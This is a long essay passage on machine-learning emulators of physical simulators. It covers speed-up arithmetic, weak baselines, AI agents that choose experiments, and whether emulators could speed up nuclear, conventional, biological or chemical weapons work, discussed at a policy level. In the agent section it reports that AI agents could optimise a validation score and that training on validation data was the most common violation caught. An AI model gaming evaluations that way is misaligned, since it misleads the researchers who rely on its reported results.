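Weather emulators trained on ERA5 learn from observations as well as from the weather model used to produce the dataset. The observations keep the data closer to the real atmosphere than the model would be if it ran freely, so an emulator can learn from corrections that the physics model never received. This helps explain how emulators came to beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on average.

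The gain is largest for quantities that the observations constrain well, which do not include rainfall. Wilke (2026) notes in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* that weather emulators also inherit the structural assumptions of the reanalysis they are trained on.

Training on observations also narrows the range of climates in an emulator's training data. Between 1940 and 2022, carbon dioxide rose from about 310 to 420 parts per million, a factor of less than 1.4. The simulations that Clark and colleagues designed for their newest emulator covered a 64-fold range. Wilke points out that observational data record what happened but not why, whereas a researcher can rerun a simulator with a single parameter changed. The limited variation in the observations helps explain the errors that emulators trained on ERA5 made when the ocean warmed.

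A modeller could combine the two sources as the fusion researchers did, by training on simulations of many climates and then fine-tuning on reanalysis. Schmidt and colleagues point out that such emulators are harder to check. If an emulator only copies a climate model, researchers can check it with the same diagnostics they use on the model, but an emulator that departs from the model to fit other data no longer has a single reference to match.

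The correction would also come entirely from observations of the present climate. If a climate model makes the tropics 1 K too cold today, we cannot tell from those observations whether the error would be 1 K, 2 K or zero in a world 4 K warmer. Knowing the physical cause of the error would help, because a modeller could then fix the cause and use the simulator to compute its effect in the warmer world. The fusion team could test its assumption by firing the next shot, but climate researchers have no measurements of that future world, and comparing the result with another climate model would introduce that model's own errors.

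## How much faster can emulators make research?

The fusion team could correct its emulator with data from the next shot, but a faster emulator wouldn't let the laser fire more often. An emulator saves more time when its users rarely still need the simulator, its training took few runs, and simulation makes up much of the project.

### From a fast prediction to a faster project

Suppose an emulator makes a prediction in a hundredth of the time that a simulator run takes. Users also send a share c of their queries to the simulator, because a detector flags them or as a random check. Measured in simulator runs, the average query then takes 1/100 + c, so the gain is

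1 / (1/100 + c)

With no checks, the speedup is 100-fold. It falls to about 16.7-fold if users check 5% of queries with the simulator and to about 4.8-fold if they check 20%. Making the network another 10,000 times faster would raise these figures only to 20 and 5. Widening the training regime helps much more, because fewer queries then need the simulator.

Generating training data adds a fixed amount of computation. If training takes 10,000 simulator runs and each prediction saves 99% of a run, the emulator reduces total computation only after about 10,100 queries. If a user makes 100,000 queries and checks 5% of them against the simulator, the total is 10,000 runs for training data, 5,000 for checks and the equivalent of 1,000 for predictions. The emulator then reduces computation by a factor of 100,000/16,000, or about 6.

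This calculation covers only computation, and the gain in calendar time can be larger because a laboratory with many processors can produce its training runs in parallel, whereas each run in a design search often depends on the result of the one before. An emulator can also make possible a study that nobody would otherwise attempt, such as the fusion team's search for the flaws behind each shot.

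The last step is to calculate the speedup for the whole project. If simulation takes 30% of a project's time, eliminating it leaves 70%, so the project runs about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). The table gives the overall speedup for other cases.

| Simulation's share of project time | Simulation 5 times faster | 17 times faster | 100 times faster | Simulation takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
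| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 10 |

An emulator's speed matters most in projects that consist almost entirely of simulation. In the first row, a user who checks a fifth of the predictions loses almost none of the speedup.

### How weak baselines inflated the speed-ups

The factor of 100 is itself often an exaggeration. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of learned and standard solvers on equations related to fluid flow. Of these, 76 reported that the learned solver was faster, but 60 of the 76 (79%) compared it with an unnecessarily slow standard solver, and only 14 made a clearly fair comparison.

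One common mistake was to compare an emulator's rough prediction with a much more accurate simulation. On a three-dimensional grid four times coarser in each direction, a solver has 64 times fewer cells and typically needs about four times fewer time steps, so it runs about 256 times faster than on the fine grid without any machine learning. A fair test uses a standard solver coarsened until its error matches the emulator's. The other mistake was to compare the emulator with a slow numerical method when a much faster one existed.

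McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. One claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown. They also found signs that researchers left out unfavourable results. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 80% mentioned speed or computational cost relative to standard solvers in the abstract. Only 8% mentioned it in a sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that standard solvers are known to beat.

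Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather, climate and quantum mechanics, so the 79% does not apply to emulators in general. Two comparisons from 2026 nevertheless point in the same direction. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared one type of network with well-chosen solvers on flow through porous material, a two-dimensional fluid flow and the air pressure on cars, leaving out the computation needed for training. On all three problems, the network was much faster at low or moderate accuracy, but the standard solvers did better at high accuracy. Adding training data or enlarging the network brought diminishing improvements.

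The network was faster for a different reason in each case. For porous material, its operations suited modern processors better. For the fluid flow, it took a few large time steps instead of many small ones. For cars, it predicted the pressure on the surface without computing the airflow around the car, which an engineer may not need.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included training time in its comparison. On flow through porous material, a network trained on 1,000 solutions made up for its training time after about 30,000 queries on a 64 × 64 grid and about 900,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. The finer grid made the network slower but no more accurate, because its error came from the limited training data, so a coarse standard solver could still match its accuracy. The paper also recalculated the speedup for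 the showcase application in the article that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used emulator design. The speedup fell from 440-fold per query to about 1.5-fold when data generation and training were included.

Climate emulators look better by the same arithmetic. ACE2-SOM, described earlier, was trained on 120 simulated years, which its physics-based model can produce in about 11 days. The emulator then simulates 1,000 years in less than a day, compared with 91 days for the physics model. Counting the 11 days but not the time to train the network, the emulator is about 8 times faster for 1,000 years and about 50 times faster for 10,000. A coarser version of the physics model, the obvious way to save compute, had much larger errors than the emulator.

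### Candidates proposed and candidates confirmed

A faster search produces more candidate materials, drugs or designs, which researchers then have to make and test. Anima Anandkumar, who led the development of neural operators, argues in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) that this step is the main obstacle. She compares discovery to searching for a needle in a haystack, where a bigger haystack doesn't help. Her example is an announcement of 2.2 million new crystal structures found with AI, many of which did not function as predicted when researchers tested them.

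The number of laboratory tests an emulator saves depends heavily on how often it wrongly passes candidates that don't work. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works and the emulator passes 90% of the working ones. If it also wrongly passes 1% of the others, about 11 of every 1,000 candidates go to the laboratory, and researchers need about 12 tests per success. If it wrongly passes 10%, they need about 112. Testing at random would take 1,000. Screening ten times as many candidates would produce ten times as many successes, but each success would take the same number of tests.

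The rate at which an emulator wrongly passes candidates is hard to know in advance. It tends to be higher for candidates unlike the training data, which are often the ones researchers want. Searching for the best predicted score also favours candidates that the emulator overrates, so the top-scoring candidates include more wrong passes than a random sample would.

Emulators can sometimes remove most of the testing. Anandkumar describes a catheter whose inner shape a neural operator helped design so that bacteria could not easily swim up it into the body. The design cut bacterial contamination about a hundredfold, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments instead of the usual rounds of trial and error. The problem suited the method because liquid flow through a tube follows known equations and only the shape had to be designed. With a new crystal, by contrast, researchers also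 have to make the material, and the emulator usually predicts only whether it would be stable.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) compares how long it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds, while a DFT calculation on a material takes hours and an attempt to make the material can take months. If a team runs a 12-hour calculation on one material and then spends 60 days making it, the calculation takes less than 1% of the total time, so an emulator would save little. If the team screens 1,000 materials for each one it makes, the calculations take 500 days on a single machine, and an emulator would save a great deal of time.

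Broader measurements provide little evidence about confirmed discoveries, such as new materials or drugs, because they mostly count papers and citations. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers, in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. Productive scientists may simply be quicker to adopt AI. The range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, which would be a natural result if AI works best where data are already plentiful.

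### Does the slowest step set the pace?

Economists have a general version of this question. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks with weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, total output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For s = 30%, the factor is 1.2 at σ = 0.3, the value they use for the economy, and 2.9 at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 or above it has no limit. The formula assumes that the people in the remaining tasks carry on as before. A research team would move the time it saves to the remaining work, which changes the exponent to 1/(1 − σ) and raises the factor at σ = 0.3 to 1.7. If σ is 0, so that no task can replace another, this version gives the 1.4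 from the start of the section.

The disagreement about experiments is largely about σ, which measures how easily predictions can replace experiments. Better emulators shorten the slow experimental step if good predictions can replace some experiments, but not if every project needs a fixed number of them.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from machines taking over new tasks, and little came from machines getting faster at the same ones. By analogy, an emulator that becomes accurate on cases that now need an experiment is worth more than one that becomes faster on cases it already handles. The 87% depends on estimates of past automation that they obtained from ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

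Their projections depend heavily on the assumptions. If automation continues as it has in the private sector, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer sector has, growth explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster projection is too slow, because automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. None of these figures measures how well predictions can replace laboratory experiments.

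Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a much larger effect on biology. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (quoted by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in *AI in Science*, 2026), he predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He also lists slow experiments and unpredictable systems among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI cannot shorten takes up at most a tenth of the time research takes now. His forecast therefore requires AI to get far more out of each experiment or make experiments much faster.

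Agrawal and colleagues' model allows for the first of these. In it, scientific productivity is the product of terms for asking questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. The design term measures how much each test yields, so a tenfold improvement in that term makes research ten times as productive even if testing is no faster. The catheter is an example. But this requires the designs to really improve, and an emulator that passes many false candidates leaves the yield per test low.

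Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim for replacing experiments with thought in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even a very intelligent AI would sometimes have to wait for results, but argue that it could find answers in existing data, run many quick tests at once, untangle complicated results or build faster instruments. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after using better methods and equipment to map most of the genome in the final two years.

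The faulty simulator described earlier shows both the strength and the limit of this argument. Three corrections fitted the same experiment, and their predictions differed clearly only far from it. A careful researcher would run the second experiment far from the first, where a single result could rule out two of the corrections. Without that result, nobody could work out which correction was right by thinking longer about the first experiment.

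Existing data sometimes contain useful information that no one has used. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study that trained a model on previously unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The reactions the model selected worked better than those experienced chemists chose. The training data required no new lab work only because people had already done the experiments.

Many quick tests can replace one careful test if their errors are independent. The average of 100 tests, each with ten times the random error of the careful test, is as precise as that one test. If all 100 share a bias, averaging doesn't remove it. For the same reason, an ensemble of similar networks can agree on a wrong answer. The Human Genome Project sped up because its researchers improved the physical measurement. This supports the claim that clever people can strengthen a weak link, but it is little evidence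 that they can do without it. The project also finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of only 15%.

### When AI agents build the emulators

The arithmetic so far assumes that people decide which simulations to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model described the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every trial, wrote and ran the code. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, who had the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor.

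The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration, so models have improved much faster at matching an expert's result with less computation than at surpassing it.

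Building an emulator resembles these problems, because an agent can run an experiment and get a score within hours. If an agent could cut the 10,000 training runs in the first example by the same factor, to about 4,300, the gain after 100,000 queries with 5% checked would rise from about 6 to about 10. But if simulation takes 30% of a project's time, the overall gain would rise only from 1.34 to 1.37. Better choices may also save less here, as the 10% saving in Vakhshouri's fusion tests suggests.

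An agent could also make an emulator look better than it is. TasteVal's agents tried to raise a validation score. For an emulator, that score is usually the held-out error, which had essentially no relation to how long Thümmler and Kuroda's stellar simulations ran. An agent that optimizes it could quickly produce an emulator that fails outside the training regime. Whoever sets the task has to test the emulator on cases deliberately left out of the training data, and keep those cases from the agent. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models, but training on the validation data was the most common violation among all the invalid submissions they caught.

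Agents matter more for the rest of the project. Imagine that simulation takes 30% of the time, other computer work such as programming and analysis 40%, and laboratory experiments 30%:

| Change | Project speed-up |
|---|---|
| Emulators remove the simulation time | 1.4 |
| Emulators also halve the number of experiments | 1.8 |
| Emulators and agents remove all computer work, experiments unchanged | 3.3 |
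| Both, with half as many experiments | 6.7 |

With these invented shares, a tenfold speed-up would require all the computer work to disappear and two thirds of the experiments as well.

It also matters whether agents can decide what to study. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models' proposals matched the broad directions of later human research but did much worse on concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model could lose points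 for a better idea. TasteVal scores results instead, but on problems that someone has already chosen.

Agents that write simulators could reduce the need for emulators. McGreivy and Hakim found that many machine learning researchers lack the expertise to choose an efficient numerical method, and that a better method often beat the neural network. An agent with that expertise could give every laboratory a faster solver. The solver would need no training data and would still work under conditions where an emulator fails, as long as its equations hold there.

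## Could emulators speed up the development of dangerous weapons?

Weapons research relies on the same kinds of prediction as civilian research, so emulators can speed it up, and mislead it, in the same ways. How much a weapons programme could gain depends mostly on four questions:

1. Do training data cover the conditions of interest? The emulators of crystals, cyclones and climate described earlier mostly failed where their training data contained no close neighbours of the new case.
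2. Is there a trusted reference simulator? It supplies training data, and the correct answers for cases that a detector flags.
3. Can the developers check results without a slow or visible experiment? A slow experiment limits the overall speed-up, and a visible one can expose a secret programme.
4. How costly is a wrong prediction? If mistakes cost little, developers can skip most checks. If one mistake can ruin the project, they have to check so many predictions that the emulator saves little time.

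The answers differ between kinds of weapon, and between an experienced state and a newcomer working on the same kind.

### Conventional vehicles

Emulators are well suited to designing aircraft and underwater vehicles. Engineers have mature programs for computing the flow around a vehicle, manufacturers have decades of data, and flight tests are legal and routine. A poor design wastes money, but testing usually reveals the problem before the vehicle enters service.

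Defence firms already use emulators for this work. *Physics AI Models Have Potential to Speed Weapon Development* (Tegler, 2026) describes Luminary Cloud, a Californian start-up that sells emulators for designing submarines, pumps and the drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Its co-founder, Juan Alonso, said that its platform runs simulations 100 times faster than the older tools many firms use, that a client can have a trained emulator in a week instead of years, and that the emulators are accurate to within 1% if the data are good enough. These are the vendor's own figures, and the article cites no independent test of them. The 100-fold speed-up is also for the simulations that produce the training data, and McGreivy and Hakim's review showed how much such comparisons depend on the older tool chosen. Northrop Grumman worked with Luminary and Nvidia on an emulator for designing a spacecraft's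 thruster nozzle, but Alonso confirmed that the collaboration had not yet produced any hardware.

Two government researchers whom Tegler interviewed were more cautious. Dan Turner of Sandia National Laboratories said that emulators work well for problems close to their training data, such as a new winglet (the upturned tip of a wing) at a company with decades of winglet data. He said the real test is designs outside that range, where getting within even 4% would be astounding. Erica Briscoe of DARPA, the US military's research agency, expects emulators to help with simple parts sooner than with complex systems that have moving parts and controls. Each extra feature that designers can vary multiplies the number of possible designs, so a given amount of training data covers a smaller share of them.

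In the near term, emulators are therefore likely to speed up the design of variations on familiar vehicles, which favours established manufacturers with large archives. A new vehicle also needs engines, software, factories and trials, so faster design shortens only part of the project.

### Nuclear laboratories with test archives

The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992 and has since relied heavily on simulation to judge whether its weapons remain safe and reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) describe how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for these weapons, plans to use AI. They report emulators up to 1,000 times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy", which would let designers explore options that previously took too much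 computation. The strategy doesn't identify the simulations behind this figure or give the size of the loss in accuracy, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

According to the strategy, a good emulator may need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, but the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of old weapon tests. They plan to fill the gap with simulations. Because errors can have severe consequences, the laboratories also have much stricter accuracy requirements than industry or universities. Until researchers can tell when such models are trustworthy, Ahrens and colleagues would limit them in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions, or require a person to review the results.

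Running more simulations can widen the emulator's training regime, but it doesn't widen the range in which measurements have confirmed the simulator. The emulator can be both fast and trustworthy for a design close to ones the country has tested, but for a very different design it may match the simulator closely while both are wrong. Fusion researchers could check their ignition forecast by firing another shot, but no equivalent check exists for a complete weapon without a nuclear test.

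Later public statements suggest that NNSA has expanded its use of AI. According to The Washington Times (2025), a nominee for a senior NNSA post told a congressional committee that the agency uses AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead, and that new applications could give it "a continued advantage" over adversaries. In November 2025, the Department of Energy began the Genesis Mission, which connects its laboratories' supercomputers and AI systems. Scientific American reports that the mission will use AI to search the department's archive, including results from classified experiments and weapons tests. In a request to industry, NNSA listed preparing training data among its main interests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes AI as working alongside experimental data and physics-based models, which fits the strategy's caution about replacing either.

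The most concrete public result is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that NNSA announced in June 2026. Its laboratories developed the vehicle with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA says development was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than with traditional manufacturing, so 3D printing may account for much of the gain. Engineers can also test such a vehicle in flight, so the case resembles conventional aircraft design more than warhead design.

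*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 experts. They thought AI could automate parts of weapons research with a lot of existing data, such as simulations and studies of how weapons age. They considered this less risky than using AI to advise leaders on whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### Why a newcomer gains less

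A state without nuclear weapons has no archive of nuclear test data. It might write a simulator, perhaps with help from AI agents, and train an emulator on it. The emulator would quickly reproduce the simulator's answers, including the wrong ones, and the state would have no full-scale measurements to show which were wrong. A nuclear test would provide those measurements, but monitors would probably detect it.

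Most newcomers to nuclear weapons are held back less by simulation than by a lack of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Producing this material takes large facilities that inspectors and satellites look for. A programme that spends most of its time producing it would finish only slightly sooner even if an emulator removed all the simulation time. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (2025) calls access to such material the main bottleneck for non-state groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports that nuclear security experts repeatedly ranked theft of the material among the most severe risks.

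Bajema and Zarka (2025) similarly conclude in *Revolution or Evolution?* that AI makes nuclear weapons work more efficient for states but not much more accessible, because it can't produce fissile material or replace hands-on experience. States with classified data and the money for custom models gain the most. Newcomers may have little reason to use AI at all, since other countries solved many of the scientific problems decades ago by conventional methods. The year-long study, funded by a US defence agency, combined a specialist survey with interviews and a workshop.

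The study's evidence is expert opinion, because few historical cases exist. AI has also improved a great deal since September 2025, and Bajema and Zarka warned that their assessment could change quickly. Better predictions alone would not weaken the argument about material, though. AI would also have to make the material easier to produce, buy or hide.

### The proliferation argument

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that emulators could speed up the development of dangerous weapons. They describe a race between technologies that help a state build a weapon secretly and technologies that help others detect it. Commercial demand continuously improves AI, 3D printing and simulation software, whereas governments tend to improve detection occasionally, usually after a crisis. If the enabling technologies pull ahead, secret programmes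 become more attractive.

Their model gives each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. The ability to evade it starts at 20 and follows

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where t is the time in years and g sets the speed of growth. The score grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off towards 120. States attempt a secret programme at a rate of 5% a year in total. The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between the scores. It is about 98% when detection leads by 10 points and about 12% when it trails by 10, and it never falls below 10%. The table gives the results over ten years, with the year of overtaking calculated from the formula.

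| Scenario | Initial doubling time of the evasion score | Evasion overtakes detection | Chance of at least one undetected attempt | With large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% | 32% |

In another version, more states try when evasion has a large lead, making attempts up to four times as frequent. This raises the chance in the transformative case to 76%.

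The results follow almost directly from the assumptions. While evasion is ahead of detection, about 90% of attempts stay hidden, so the expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.045 for each year of the lead. In the transformative case, a lead of 8.9 years gives 0.40, which corresponds to the 33% in the table. The calculation therefore depends mainly on when evasion overtakes detection, and no measurement establishes that date. The seven-month doubling time comes from the pace of AI progress, on the assumption that the ability to hide a weapons programme grows just as fast.

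The objection about fissile material concerns the ceiling of 120, which Allison and Herzog include because they accept that material and physics limit what AI can do. But the ceiling is more than twice the starting level of detection, so it takes effect too late to matter much. If it were 40, evasion would never overtake detection, and the chance of an undetected attempt would stay below 1% however fast AI improved. In reply to the general objection, Allison and Herzog say that AI could also help produce material and that 3D printing could make the work less conspicuous. The dispute is therefore about how much AI can hide a large industrial process, which their model doesn't address directly.

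Allison and Herzog describe their model as a way to organize the discussion, not as a forecast. It is useful for that purpose because it shows why a detection upgrade that comes two years earlier can be worth more than one twice as large. It is weaker as an argument about emulators, because its main mechanism is a language model that substitutes for scarce experts. Allison and Herzog also expect specialized models to appear mostly where there is commercial demand, so companies have little reason to build an emulator useful only for weapons.

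### Biology has no simulator to copy

An emulator of air flow can learn from a program that solves known equations. Nobody has a comparable program for an infection, so most biological design tools learn from laboratory measurements. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment. When such a tool makes a doubtful prediction, its users have to test it in the laboratory because they have no simulator to check it against.

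The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what these tools could contribute to biological weapons. It found that they could already design simple molecules, including toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. When used to modify an existing pathogen, they might predict a few specific features, but the data were insufficient and the interactions too complex for them to do more. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no data that could train a tool to do so. In every case, someone would still have to make and test the design, and AI did not necessarily make that easier.

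Researchers have since used a biological model to generate a substantially modified virus, so part of the committee's third finding is out of date. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and scientists can grow such viruses and measure the results safely. The result does not show that a model could predict how a virus would spread or cause disease among people, a task for which the committee found the data lacking.

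The newest official assessment is the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November. It notes that researchers still have to synthesize an AI-generated design and evaluate it in the laboratory to learn whether it has any practical use, and that many designs may not be viable.

Other kinds of AI may ease the laboratory work that limits what emulators can contribute. The Congressional Research Service describes automated laboratories that run experiments with little human involvement, and the National Academies expect that better ones could reduce the barriers to building and testing designs. In one 2025 test, a language model scored higher than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. Other trials measured how much language models help novices with harmless stand-in tasks. Earlier trials found small or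 no effects, while a later one found substantial help.

For chemical weapons, Bajema and Zarka expect only incremental gains. Chemistry has reference simulators, but they can't predict a molecule's effect on the body, and learned interatomic potentials often misjudge how fast reactions run. Existing agents already work, so there is little reason to search for new ones, and the main obstacles are obtaining ingredients and handling dangerous substances. Bajema and Zarka also point out that turning a biological agent into a usable weapon has few civilian parallels, so AI has little relevant data to learn from.

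The consequences of errors are harder to assess. A state that depends on a weapon for deterrence needs it to work reliably. A small group may accept a high risk of failure, but each failed attempt uses materials and increases the chance of discovery. Treaties and national laws restrict realistic tests, so the public evidence comes mainly from tests with harmless substitutes.

### Controls on data, codes and models

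If a tool's abilities depend on its training data, governments can watch for dangerous data before the tool exists. The National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy based on this idea. If someone collects a dataset that could enable a worrying capability, agencies would start testing models for that capability, and if they find it, they would look for attempts to use it.

A stricter approach is to limit access to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes legal and technical controls on the small share of biological data most likely to enable misuse, leaving the rest open. Producing biological data takes money and expertise, so controlling the data may be more practical than controlling the software. Some developers already leave sensitive data out of training, and the proposal would replace their separate decisions with a common process.

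The National Academies doubt that removing selected data points can block a risky prediction without also blocking useful ones, and they see excluding large amounts of data as the main option. The withheld-data experiments described earlier support this, since models often still predicted the missing cases when similar elements, or strong cyclones from other oceans, remained in the training data. An exclusion works only if it also covers cases that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and those cases may be valuable to medicine.

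*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes that filtering the training data isn't enough, because users can later fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed data are also hard to obtain, which is a reason to combine it with access controls.

Controls on a sensitive simulation code are incomplete unless they also cover its emulators and the stored runs used to train them. An emulator reproduces its simulator's answers throughout its training regime, so anyone who obtains it gets much of the information the code could provide there. Allison and Herzog propose extending export controls to openly released AI models that someone could fine-tune for weapons work, but they don't discuss emulators of sensitive codes. A stolen emulator is still less useful than the code, because the thief could not run new simulations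 to extend it.

Specialized models also receive less scrutiny than general chatbots. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. The Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet* describes plans for open benchmarks that test the Genesis Mission's models for robustness, generalizability, scientific validity and safety. To judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators need to know how far beyond its training regime it stays accurate, including after fine-tuning on a little extra data. Testing this in the most dangerous cases requires correct answers that are themselves sensitive. Evaluators can use harmless stand-ins instead, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to the dangerous cases.

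Current US rules mostly apply when a design becomes physical. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of design software, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as certain countries. A November 2026 policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the order. These checks apply regardless of which model produced the design or how accurate the model is. But the requirement covers only federally funded buyers, and the US standards agency has warned that current screening tools could miss some AI-designed sequences.
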